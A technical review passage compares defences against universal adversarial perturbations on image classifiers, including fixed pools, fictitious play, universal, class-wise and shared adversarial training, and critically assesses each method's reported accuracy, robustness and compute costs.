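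The first defences against universal perturbations reused the attack's results to save computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs, adding a random one of the ten to each training image with probability 0.5. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round, with ten new perturbations, gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, and more rounds did not improve on 76.2%.

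To reduce overfitting, they had already scaled each perturbation separately for each image, to the smallest size that fooled the network, without changing its direction. Using the same size for every image led to more overfitting.

Ten perturbations cover very little of what an attacker could use. The same attack can produce many perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so learning to resist ten of them may not help much against the others.

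Hayes and Danezis replaced the pool with a generator, a second neural network that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. They trained it to produce perturbations that fool a fixed classifier. The loss excludes images on which the perturbation already fools the classifier, which keeps a few images from dominating. Once trained, the generator produces a new perturbation from each new set of random numbers, with no further attack steps.

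They then alternated attack and defence for 20 rounds, using a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10. In each round, they trained a new generator against the current classifier and retrained the classifier on that generator's perturbations. The retrained classifier correctly labelled nearly all images attacked by that generator, but the next generator fooled it again. Over the 20 rounds, the attack's success fell by only 25%, and then neither the attack nor the defence improved further.

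Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of perturbations from the same generator and found that they differed pixel by pixel but had very similar structure, so the unlimited supply of perturbations was less varied than it sounds. Training the generator also took a lot of computation. At the 500 epochs they used for CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, one generator takes about 195,500 pairs of forward and backward passes through the classifier, about as many as in 62 epochs of seven-step PGD training.

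### A growing set from fictitious play

Pérolat and colleagues kept all the old perturbations and added new ones during training. They took the idea from fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games between two players. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the other has played so far. Here one player is the classifier, which tries to lower the loss, and the other is an attacker they call the "conman", who tries to raise it. In the exact version of the method, round n has two steps:

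1. The conman looks for the perturbation δₙ that maximises the average loss over all the classifiers from earlier rounds.
2. The trainer fits a new classifier to minimise the average loss over the clean dataset and the copies of it altered by each earlier perturbation.

After the last round, the system picks one of its classifiers at random to label each image. Storing a perturbation takes no more memory than storing an image, but storing every classifier soon becomes impractical. Pérolat and colleagues therefore train a single network instead of keeping the whole collection. The practical algorithm alternates between a fixed number of weight updates on the clean and altered images and a stochastic PGD attack on the current network. It adds the result of each attack to the set.

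To imitate the collection, the single network minimises the average of the training losses from all rounds. This has an odd side effect. The clean images appear in the loss of every round, while the newest perturbation appears only in the latest. After n rounds of averaging, perturbation j has the weight

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

and the clean images get the same expression with j = 0, plus 1/(n + 1) for the initial round. For n = 10, the clean images make up 35.7% of the loss, the oldest perturbation 17.5% and the newest 0.9%. Equal weights would give each of them 10%. The network therefore trains least on the perturbation that best fits its current weaknesses.

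The algorithm spreads the computation for each attack over many updates. On CIFAR-10, each attack took 20,000 steps. Pérolat and colleagues report 5,000 updates between attacks in their text but 10,000 in their table of settings, so training took three to five forward-backward passes per update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. The actual computation was lower still because the attack used smaller batches than training did.

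Pérolat and colleagues measured accuracy under a newly computed perturbation that the network had not trained on. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16, their network was slightly less accurate on clean images than a normally trained one, but more accurate than one with per-input adversarial training. Under attack it was more accurate than both, and per-input training gave no robustness. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 8, its accuracy under attack almost matched its clean accuracy. They also tested universal patches on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where they compared their method only with standard training and found that it made networks more robust.

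Mummadi and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They reran the fixed pool and the growing set on CIFAR-10, and under stochastic PGD both gave a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than per-input training, while taking more than 16 times as long per epoch. Their version of the growing set differed from the original because it gave all perturbations equal weight and computed them with the much slower DeepFool-based attack, which explains much of the extra time. But they report that its balance of accuracy and robustness was similar to the original's. The main disagreement is therefore about per-input training, which failed completely for Pérolat and colleagues at ε = 16. Mummadi and colleagues obtained a radius of 58.3 with it at ε = 14, and Shafahi and colleagues also found it effective at ε = 8. The advantage of fictitious play in the original experiments probably came from an unusually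 weak baseline.

### Why models overfit to slowly changing sets

A network can easily learn to ignore a fixed perturbation, because training adds the same pattern to thousands of different images, always with the correct label. Ignoring that one pattern lowers the training loss just as well as becoming robust in general, so training doesn't favour general robustness. This shortcut isn't available in per-input training, because the attack recomputes every perturbation against the current weights.

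Adding a new perturbation from time to time helps only briefly. In Pérolat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the set of perturbations stays fixed for 5,000 to 10,000 updates between attacks, or 26 to 51 epochs with batches of 256. The network has plenty of time to adapt to the set, and the attacker then needs only one direction that the set doesn't cover.

The contest between generator and classifier is the most direct evidence of overfitting. Each retrained classifier resisted the perturbations it had seen but failed against new ones from the same kind of attack. Mummadi and colleagues also think overfitting probably caused the weak results. Limited network capacity is an unlikely cause, because the same architecture became more robust, at similar clean accuracy, when they trained it on perturbations recomputed for every batch.

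## How does universal adversarial training keep one perturbation up to date?

Universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation δ throughout training and updates it with one gradient step per batch. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so a δ that caused errors before the step should still be a good starting point after it. Shafahi and colleagues designed the method to avoid running a full attack on every batch. The main version takes twice as much computation as standard training, and a lighter version adds almost none.

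### One gradient step per batch

The method tries to minimise the universal risk directly, with the training set standing in for the whole data distribution. In the alternating version, each batch goes through the network twice:

1. The trainer adds the current δ to every image, computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss.
2. The trainer runs the same images, still with δ added, through the updated network, computes the gradient with respect to δ, and updates δ to raise the loss.

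Universal adversarial training updates δ on each batch with one step of stochastic PGD, using a step size of ε, and starts the next batch from the updated δ. Each batch takes two forward-backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

The simultaneous version gets the gradients for both the weights and δ from one backward pass. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers to compute the gradients for the weights. Continuing it past the first layer gives the gradient for the pixels of each altered image with little extra computation. Because δ is added to every image, its gradient is the average of these pixel gradients. The trainer then updates the weights and δ together, so each batch needs only one forward and one backward pass. The only other difference is that the step for δ now uses the weights from before the update. Shafahi and colleagues later extended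 this method to per-input perturbations, as "free" adversarial training.

### What a step of size ε does

A step of size ε is very large because the allowed range is only 2ε wide. If δ starts at zero, each of its entries is always −ε, 0 or +ε. The next table shows one entry over five batches with ε = 8, and compares steps of size ε with steps of size 1.

| Batch | Direction of the step | δ with step 8 | δ with step 1 |
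|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | up | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | up | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | down | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | down | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | up | 0 | 1 |

Shafahi and colleagues do not state the starting value, but it hardly matters. Two consecutive steps in the same direction add up to 2ε, the full width of the range, so they take an entry from any starting value to the limit. After that, the entry can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

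Those two steps also erase the contribution of earlier batches. If the direction were random from batch to batch, it would take three batches on average to get two equal steps in a row. An entry therefore keeps a stable value only if nearly every batch pushes it the same way. Very little can accumulate with this step size, although Shafahi and colleagues write that the updates to δ accumulate throughout training. They also say that δ is more accurately described as "mini-batch universal", which fits this calculation better.

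A simple model shows how much strength the attack loses. Suppose each batch pushes an entry up with probability p and down otherwise, independently of the other batches. With step size α, the share of time the entry spends at the value kα is then proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{k}$$

For p = 0.6 and ε = 8, a step of 8 leaves the entry at +8 for 47% of the time, at 0 for 32% and at −8 for 21%. Its average value is 2.1. With a step of 1, the entry is positive 96% of the time and averages 6.0. The small step is better at picking out a weak but consistent direction, which is what a universal perturbation needs. On the other hand, it takes at least 16 batches to move from one limit to the other, while the large step takes two. (In real training the probabilities would change with δ and with the weights, so the model only illustrates the effect of the step size.)

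Shafahi and colleagues used a step of 1 when they attacked a trained network with fixed weights. During training, the large step may help because it changes δ a lot from one batch to the next, giving the network less chance to learn to ignore one particular pattern.

Their comparison of update rules is consistent with this. They measured the network's accuracy on each batch just before and just after updating δ. With the sign rule, the update clearly lowered accuracy. With a plain gradient step, they saw no difference between the two accuracies, and the resulting network was relatively vulnerable to universal attacks. A δ that barely changes carries the same risk of overfitting as a fixed one. But the rules differ in more than step size, so the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller sign step would have worked better.

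The step size also matters when comparing results between papers. Metzen and colleagues reran the method with a step of 0.01 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 255. They limited universal perturbations to ε = 20 on the same 0 to 255 scale, so their δ moved by about an eighth of ε per batch.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 updates with batches of 128 and ε = 8. They attacked the finished networks with stochastic PGD and related optimisers.

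| Training | Pass pairs per update | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM on each input | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| 7-step PGD on each input | 8 | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The alternating version loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training, and the attack lowers accuracy by only another 1.7 points. Training with FGSM on each input takes the same amount of compute but gives far less protection. The simultaneous version is as robust as seven-step PGD training, uses an eighth as many forward-backward pass pairs, and is about six points more accurate on clean images. Perturbations made with DeepFool did less damage than those made with stochastic PGD, leaving the alternating version at 93.3% accuracy.

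PGD training is still clearly better when the attacker can compute a perturbation for each image. Under a 20-step per-input PGD attack, the alternating version classified 17.2% of the images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network and 0% for both standard and FGSM training. An accuracy of 17.2% is too low to be useful, but a nonzero result is surprising because the network had trained on only one shared δ at a time.

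The variety of perturbations seen in training may explain this. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a network by updating δ with Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over many batches, instead of the sign step. Accuracy under universal perturbations was almost the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under per-input PGD was only 2.6%. Updating δ more smoothly seems to give robustness to universal perturbations without much robustness to other attacks.

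Universally trained networks were also useful for attacking other networks. Per-input perturbations computed on the alternating version reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 22.0%, whereas those computed on the PGD-trained network left it at 77.4%. An attacker without access to a model's weights could therefore benefit from training their own model with this defence.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

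Because the method takes little compute, Shafahi and colleagues could run it on ImageNet at ε = 10, where per-input training had failed. They used AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier.

| Training of AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, alternating | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Making the model robust lowers accuracy more here than on CIFAR-10. The alternating version loses about seven points of clean accuracy, and the attack lowers accuracy by another 7.5 points. The simultaneous version needs half the computation but is much less robust, losing 20 points to the attack.

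They also trained ResNet-101, a much deeper network, and report 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% after standard training. This figure is hard to reconcile with AlexNet's. It is only 2.4 points below the 76.8% that an even deeper network, ResNet-152, reaches on *clean* images after standard training. Either larger networks can become robust with almost no loss of accuracy, or the attack missed stronger perturbations.

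### Can one perturbation keep up with the weights?

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a δ updated in such small steps could keep up with the changes in the weights. They were also concerned that gradient steps, which only lead uphill from the current δ, could miss a much more damaging perturbation elsewhere in the allowed range. In the earlier example, the attacker switches to v once training has lowered the loss under u, but there may be no sequence of small uphill steps from u to v.

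Even if δ reaches v, the network then trains on v alone. Nothing in the loss keeps it robust to u, so it may become vulnerable to u again. Pérolat and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the old perturbations in the training set. Metzen and colleagues also criticize the use of a single perturbation, arguing that a network easily overfits to it even while it is changing.

Shafahi and colleagues cut the learning rate of the weights from 0.1 to 0.01 after 40,000 updates and to 0.001 after 60,000, but kept updating δ in steps of ε. By the end, the weights were changing so slowly that δ had plenty of time to adapt to them. The drawback is that δ never settles, because its steps are as large at the end as at the beginning.

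A drop in accuracy after each update of δ shows that the update does some harm on the current batch, but δ may still be far from the worst perturbation. A new attack on the finished network is a better test. If δ stayed close to the worst perturbation and the network learned to resist it, the attack should lower accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the alternating version does well on this test, losing 1.7 points, while the simultaneous version loses 7.4. The losses on AlexNet show that the attack found perturbations the training had missed. Metzen and colleagues later used stronger attacks, which lowered the accuracy of universally trained networks far more.

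Updating δ and the weights simultaneously instead of in turn lowered universal accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points on AlexNet. Shafahi and colleagues had expected the order of the updates to matter little, because a universal perturbation depends only weakly on individual images.

They do not explain the difference, but a game with two numbers suggests one possible cause. Let the loss be θδ. The trainer changes θ to lower it and the attacker changes δ to raise it, each by h times the gradient. The solution is θ = δ = 0. If both move at once, then

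$$\theta' = \theta - h\delta, \qquad \delta' = \delta + h\theta, \qquad \theta'^2 + \delta'^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \delta^2)$$

so every step takes them further from the solution. If the attacker instead responds to the trainer's new value θ′, the two circle the solution at a bounded distance. Neither arrangement converges, but only the simultaneous one drifts away. Neural networks are far more complicated than this game, and clipping keeps δ from growing without limit, so the same effect may or may not be at work there.

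### One perturbation per class

A single δ also damages some classes much more than others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 and found that accuracy fell for every class except "bird". They had expected an imbalance because universal perturbations tend to contain the features of one dominant class. Training with a single δ does little to make the network robust on the classes that δ barely affects. A network they trained this way did relatively badly on birds, cats, deer and dogs when attacked.

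Class-wise universal adversarial training stores one perturbation ν_c for each class c. For every batch, the trainer adds to each image the perturbation for its true class, runs one forward and one backward pass, and updates the weights and the perturbations together. The method therefore takes the same amount of computation as the simultaneous version, but it also needs memory for one image-sized perturbation per class.

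An attacker could not use these perturbations as intended, because choosing the right one requires knowing the image's class in advance. During training the labels are available, and the restriction to one perturbation per class gives a risk between the universal and the adversarial one:

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_{\nu_c \in S}\, \mathbb{E}_{x|c}\big[L(\theta, x + \nu_c, c)\big]\Big] \;\le\; \rho_{adv}(\theta)$$

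The first inequality holds because the attacker could use the same perturbation for all classes, and the second because a per-input attacker could use each class's perturbation on every image in that class. Training against the middle quantity limits the universal risk without requiring robustness to every per-input attack. Class-wise perturbations are also a much stronger attack than a single δ. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, they reduced the accuracy of every class to about 10% or less.

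Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own implementation for the comparison. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by universal accuracy. WRN stands for wide residual network, and ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly selected ImageNet classes.

| Data and network | Standard | 7-step PGD | Single δ | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
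| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8 / 49.0 | | 89.8 / 80.2 | 89.2 / 85.0 |
| ImageNet-10, WRN-50 | 97.6 / 49.6 | | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

Storing one perturbation per class raised universal accuracy in all six comparisons and clean accuracy in four. The weakest classes improved most visibly. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from a weaker rerun of the single-perturbation baseline. Benz and colleagues got 89.8% with a single δ on a wide network, two points less than Shafahi and colleagues reported for a similar network.

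The extra perturbations help less on CIFAR-100, where they removed only about a quarter of the gap between clean and universal accuracy, compared with about nine-tenths with ten classes. A likely reason is that each perturbation is updated only on images of its own class. In a batch of 128, that is about 13 images with ten classes but only one or two with 100. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and batches of 256, most perturbations would get no images in a given batch, and the method would lose much of its ability to keep up with the changing weights.

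The attack in these tests was probably not very strong. It left the normally trained networks with nearly 50% accuracy on ImageNet-10 and about 20% on CIFAR-10, where Shafahi and colleagues got a similar network down to 9.2%. The evidence that the wide network is "almost immune" to universal attacks is therefore thin. Also, ν_c reveals the class during training, so a network could learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. This shortcut would not help against the test attack, which adds the same pattern to every class, so the high universal accuracies suggest that the networks didn't rely on it.

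Two later methods also aim to balance classes better. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training*, argue that a single δ contains excess perturbation that relates only to other classes. They compute one mask per class, preparing the next epoch's masks while the weights train. This reduces waiting time, but the masks can lag up to an epoch behind the network. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balanced Universal Perturbations for Adversarial Training*, change the attack's objective to reward perturbations that spread the wrong answers over many labels. They also split training into two stages, and report better clean and universal accuracy than earlier methods.

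### Generating the attack with a conditional network

A generator could supply many perturbations without storing any, but the outputs of Hayes and Danezis's generator looked much alike. A conditional generator takes a class label as well as random numbers, which gives the trainer some control over how varied the perturbations are.

*Universal Adversarial Training Using Auxiliary Conditional Generative Model-Based Adversarial Attack Generation* (2023) uses an AC-GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator produces an image for a requested class, and the discriminator predicts whether the image is real and which class it shows. The method trains the generator to produce images that still look like the requested class but that the classifier under attack misclassifies. The classifier then trains on these images together with other altered examples. Its average accuracy over several types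 of attack was 97.48% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 94.02% on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

These numbers provide little evidence about universal perturbations, because "universal" in the title refers to a defence against many kinds of attack. The generator makes each image from scratch, so there is no common δ to add to other images. Five of the six attacks tested, including FGSM and PGD, compute a separate perturbation for each input, and the sixth generates whole images.

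## How does shared adversarial training work, and what does it gain?

Shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch and applies each one to a group of images. Mummadi and colleagues developed it at about the same time as universal adversarial training. It takes as much computation as per-input PGD training. Compared with an undefended network, it roughly triples the size of the universal perturbation that an attacker needs and lowers clean accuracy by three to five points. Per-input training also achieves most of that gain in robustness. The additional benefit of sharing ranges from almost nothing on some ImageNet networks to nearly a factor of two on street scenes.

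### One perturbation per heap

Universal adversarial training carries a single δ from batch to batch, so δ can fall behind as the weights change. Shared adversarial training avoids this by starting again on every batch. The trainer splits a batch of d images into d/s heaps of s images each, where s is the sharedness, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer draws a random starting perturbation within the limit ε for each heap.
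2. The trainer adds each heap's perturbation to all s of its images, runs the batch through the network and computes the gradient of every image's loss with respect to its pixels.
3. The trainer averages the gradients within each heap, moves the heap's perturbation by a step α in the direction of the average's sign, and clips it to the limit.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, the trainer updates the weights to lower λ times the loss on the altered images plus 1 − λ times the loss on the clean ones.

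For a heap H, each attack step is

$$\delta_H^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta_H^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in H}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_H^{(k)}, y_i)\Big)\Big]$$

The attack updates the perturbation as stochastic PGD does, but uses the same s images at every step instead of a fresh sample. The perturbation only has to work on the images in its own heap, so the attack needs far fewer images than a universal attack.

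Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value are +3, +1, −1 and −1 in four images. Per-input PGD raises the value in the first two images and lowers it in the other two. If the four images form a heap, the average is +0.5, so the attack raises the value in all of them, although this lowers the loss on the last two. Mummadi and colleagues use their capped loss for the attack so that one badly misclassified image does not set the direction for the whole heap.

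The method is ordinary per-input adversarial training when s = 1 and applies one perturbation to the whole batch when s = d. In the most successful CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch of 128 images formed two heaps of 64, so the network trained on two perturbations per update.

Sharing adds almost no computation. Each step of per-input PGD runs the whole batch forward and backward through the network, and the backward pass produces a separate pixel gradient for every image. The shared attack runs the same passes and then averages the gradients within each heap, which takes negligible time. Both methods therefore need K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, plus one more for the clean images if λ is below 1.

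On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues used K = 4, which makes six pass pairs per update. Benz and colleagues write that shared training is 20 times slower than standard training, but give no measurement. That figure is hard to reconcile with six pass pairs per update, or with the results of Metzen and colleagues, whose five-step adversarial training took only 4.3 times as long as standard training.

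### Larger heaps give a tighter bound

Per-input training minimises the adversarial risk, which can be far above the universal risk. Shared training replaces it with a quantity between the two. For one heap H, the worst average loss that a common perturbation can cause is

$$M(H) = \max_{\delta \in S}\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The heap risk ρ_heap^(s) is the average of M(H) over random heaps of s images. Doubling the size of the heaps can never raise this risk, which always lies between the universal and the adversarial risk:

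$$\rho_{uni} \;\le\; \rho_{heap}^{(2s)} \;\le\; \rho_{heap}^{(s)} \;\le\; \rho_{adv}$$

With s = 1, each image gets its own perturbation and the heap risk equals ρ_adv. Doubling s from there gives a descending chain of upper bounds on the universal risk. To prove that merging heaps cannot raise the risk, Mummadi and colleagues combine two heaps H₁ and H₂ of equal size into one heap H. Let δ* be the worst perturbation for H. The average loss of H under δ* is the mean of the two smaller heaps' average losses under δ*. Neither of those can exceed the heap's own maximum, so

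$$M(H) \;\le\; \frac{M(H_1) + M(H_2)}{2}$$

The proof compares nested heaps, so two unrelated ways of splitting the same batch could give the opposite order. The order still holds on average over random batches, because any random heap of 2s images consists of two random heaps of s images.

The heap risk also cannot fall below the universal risk. Let δ_uni be the worst universal perturbation. A heap's attacker could choose δ_uni, so M(H) is at least the heap's average loss under δ_uni. Averaged over random heaps, that loss equals the universal risk. The bound holds only on average, since M(H) can be lower than the universal risk for a single heap of easy images.

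The earlier example had four images and three perturbations. The perturbation u gives A and B a loss of 2 and C and D a loss of 0, v does the reverse, and the zero perturbation gives every image a loss of 0.5. The next table shows the heap risk for every way of splitting the four images into heaps of equal size.

| Heaps | Worst average loss in each heap | Heap risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D separately | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
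| AB and CD | 2, 2 | 2 |
| AC and BD | 1, 1 | 1 |
| AD and BC | 1, 1 | 1 |
| ABCD | 1 | 1 |

In the pairing AB and CD, the images in each heap share a weakness, so the attacker can use u on the first heap and v on the second. In the other two pairings, u and v each damage only one image per heap. If the trainer pairs the images at random, the heap risk averages 4/3, between the adversarial risk of 2 and the universal risk of 1.

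One heap of four reaches the universal risk exactly only because these four images are the entire dataset. A real batch is a small sample, so a shared perturbation can cause a high loss in its own heap by exploiting peculiarities of those images and still be a poor universal perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues accept this because the method only needs an upper bound on the universal risk that is tighter than ρ_adv and takes no more computation to approximate.

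Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, derive a related sequence of upper bounds on the universal risk. They let each input have its own perturbation, chosen from those that fool the model on at least k inputs. As k grows, fewer perturbations qualify, so the resulting risk cannot rise. It remains an upper bound as long as the worst universal perturbation fools the model on at least k inputs.

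On the four images, with two labels, u and v each fool the model on two images, so both still qualify at k = 2, but no perturbation qualifies at k = 3. At k = 2 the bound is 2, which is no tighter than the adversarial risk. A single heap of four gives a tighter bound here because all four images must share one perturbation.

### What a few attack steps can miss

The chain of inequalities holds for exact maxima, but training uses whatever perturbations K steps of PGD find. If the attack on the heap ABCD stopped at the zero perturbation, the training loss would be 0.5, half the universal risk. Training then minimises an underestimate of an upper bound, and that underestimate could be above or below ρ_uni. Xu and Singh note that adversarial training in general underestimates the inner maximum and so gives no formal guarantee.

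Mummadi and colleagues limited the attack to four steps of ε/2 on CIFAR-10 and five steps of 0.4ε on ImageNet. Both add up to 2ε, just enough to move a pixel value across the allowed range once. Metzen and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that a few gradient steps from a random start will find a strong perturbation.

Larger heaps probably make this problem worse. A perturbation that works on 64 images is harder to find than one that works on a single image, and the attack takes K steps in both cases. Raising s therefore tightens the theoretical bound but makes the search less reliable. Raising K would help, but each extra step requires another forward and backward pass.

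The cap on the loss introduces a smaller discrepancy. The attack maximises the capped loss, but the weight update uses the uncapped cross-entropy, so even a perfect attack might fail to find the perturbation with the highest training loss.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Mummadi and colleagues started from a ResNet-20 network with 93.25% clean accuracy and a universal robustness radius of 14.9. They fine-tuned it for 65 epochs with each combination of nine values of ε (from 2 to 26), four values of λ (from 0.3 to 0.9) and three heap sizes (1, 8 or 64 images), which gave 108 networks.

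They measured each radius with a binary search over sizes from 0 to 255. In each round, they ran 200 steps of stochastic PGD at the middle of the interval. If the resulting perturbation reached the required error rate of 75%, they continued with the smaller sizes, and otherwise with the larger ones. Ten rounds narrow the interval to a width of about 0.25.

Sharing makes the training attack weaker at a given ε, so it preserves accuracy but yields less robustness. The next table shows this for ε = 8 and λ = 0.9.

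| Images per heap | Clean accuracy | Universal robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-input) | 82.97% | 50.6 |
| 8 | 88.63% | 40.3 |
| 64 | 91.42% | 32.9 |

The method is useful only if the trainer can give up the saved accuracy to train with a larger ε and get a better trade-off between accuracy and radius. Mummadi and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network of the same kind is at least as good in both accuracy and radius and better in at least one.

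With heaps of 64, the best network that lost no accuracy had a radius of 22.7, about one and a half times that of the undefended network. Allowing accuracy to fall to about 90% raised the radius to 44.1. Heaps of 8 gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and radius as per-input training, and heaps larger than 64 brought little further benefit in preliminary experiments.

Shared and per-input adversarial training were also much faster than two earlier defences. An epoch took 189 seconds with either method, compared with 3,118 seconds on average with the fixed pool of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and 3,840 seconds with the growing set of Pérolat and colleagues. Shared training also gave a better balance of accuracy and radius than either earlier defence.

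The slow DeepFool-based attack accounts for much of the extra time. Mummadi and colleagues made ten new perturbations every five epochs for the fixed pool, and one every epoch for the growing set. Pérolat and colleagues attacked far less often and used a faster method, so their original defence would take less than the 3,840 seconds.

In a second test, Mummadi and colleagues attacked the networks with DeepFool-based perturbations of size 20. Training with heaps of 64 again gave a better trade-off than per-input training and the growing set, so the advantage isn't limited to the kind of attack used in training. They did not test universal adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues evaluated that method by accuracy at ε = 8 on a different network, so the results can't be compared directly.

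### How much of the gain comes from sharing?

The threefold gain from 14.9 to 44.1 is relative to an undefended network. Per-input training takes the same time and already provides most of that gain. The next table pairs networks of similar clean accuracy, one from each method. Each entry gives accuracy, then radius.

| Per-input training | Shared training, heaps of 64 | Difference in radius |
|---|---|---|
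| 92.16% / 28.1 | 92.12% / 29.6 | 1.5 |
| 91.45% / 32.9 | 91.62% / 38.1 | 5.2 |
| 89.07% / 42.1 | 89.94% / 44.1 | 2.0 |
| 85.51% / 46.1 | 85.96% / 51.1 | 5.0 |
| 82.97% / 50.6 | 83.10% / 54.0 | 3.5 |

Mummadi and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5 at the same accuracy, which is near the top of this range. At the accuracy of their headline result, the advantage is about 2.

Even the larger differences are uncertain, because the measured radii are noisy. With heaps of 64 and λ = 0.5, the radius jumps from 29.9 to 38.1 when ε rises from 8 to 10, then falls slightly to 37.6 at ε = 14. For per-input training with the same λ, the radius drops from 93.3 at ε = 22 to 63.8 at ε = 26. Mummadi and colleagues checked each attack on only 512 test images and reported one value per setting.

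The choice of settings also favours shared training at high accuracy. Of the 36 networks trained with heaps of 64, 19 kept an accuracy above 91%, compared with four of the 36 per-input networks. The best of 19 noisy measurements will usually look better than the best of four, even if the methods are equally good. The 5.2 in the table comes from picking the best network in this way. A different shared network, with an accuracy of 91.42%, had a radius of 32.9, the same as the per-input network at 91.45%.

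Still, the shared networks do better in all five pairs, and for every per-input network with an accuracy above 82%, there is a shared network that is more accurate and at least as robust. Shared training therefore probably has a small real advantage. It can also add robustness without reducing accuracy, which none of the per-input settings did. The highest accuracy among the per-input networks was 92.16%, although a smaller ε or λ might have raised it.

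The absolute radii are probably too high. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8, Shafahi and colleagues' universal attack caused errors on about 91% of images, and Benz and colleagues' attack did so on about 79%. Mummadi and colleagues needed a perturbation size of 14.9 to reach 75%. Their network may have been more robust, but more likely their attack, which used only 16 images per step, missed stronger perturbations. They attacked all their networks in the same way, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the radii.

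Very large radii are also weak evidence of practical safety. In Mummadi and colleagues' illustrations for networks trained at large ε, the perturbation hides a cat so completely that a person couldn't classify the picture either. Increasing the radius beyond that point has no obvious value.

### Results on ImageNet photographs

Mummadi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 ImageNet classes, with 258,601 training images at their original resolution. They fine-tuned a wide residual network with 77.57% clean accuracy for 30 epochs, using a perturbation radius of 8.4 and heaps of 1 or 32 images.

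Shared training raised the radius to 14.9 while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points. At ε = 10 and λ = 1, it reached a radius of 25.6, three times that of the undefended network, and 72.7% accuracy. Per-input training with the same settings reached a radius of 27.9 but only 63.5% accuracy.

Sharing gains less than that contrast suggests, because per-input training does better with a smaller ε. At ε = 4, it gives 71.84% accuracy and a radius of 23.9, close to the shared network's result. The next table compares the methods at similar accuracy, with ε and λ chosen separately for each.

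| Per-input training | Shared training, heaps of 32 | Difference in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 75.81% / 17.9 | 76.41% / 17.4 | −0.5 |
| 74.83% / 20.2 | 75.22% / 19.7 | −0.5 |
| 71.84% / 23.9 | 72.74% / 25.6 | 1.7 |
| 66.72% / 28.9 | 66.97% / 30.1 | 1.2 |

Shared and per-input adversarial training are practically equal at about 75% accuracy. Shared training has its clearest advantage at a radius of 28.9, where its best network has 70.0% accuracy and the best per-input network has 66.7%. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion that shared training is better between 67% and 74% accuracy.

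The universal attack in this experiment took only 20 steps, although each step used 10,000 images. The radii are again noisy. With heaps of 32 and λ = 0.5, a network trained at ε = 8 had a smaller radius than one trained at ε = 2, which suggests that the attack or the training sometimes went wrong.

Metzen and colleagues later tried to include shared training in their comparison on Tiny ImageNet, which has the same 200 classes at a lower resolution, but they found no stable settings for training against perturbations of the whole image. Metzen had helped develop the method, so inexperience with it can't be the reason. The cause may be that they trained their networks from scratch, whereas Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned networks that already classified clean images well. Metzen and colleagues did get the method to train against universal patches, but it gave little protection against strong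 attacks.

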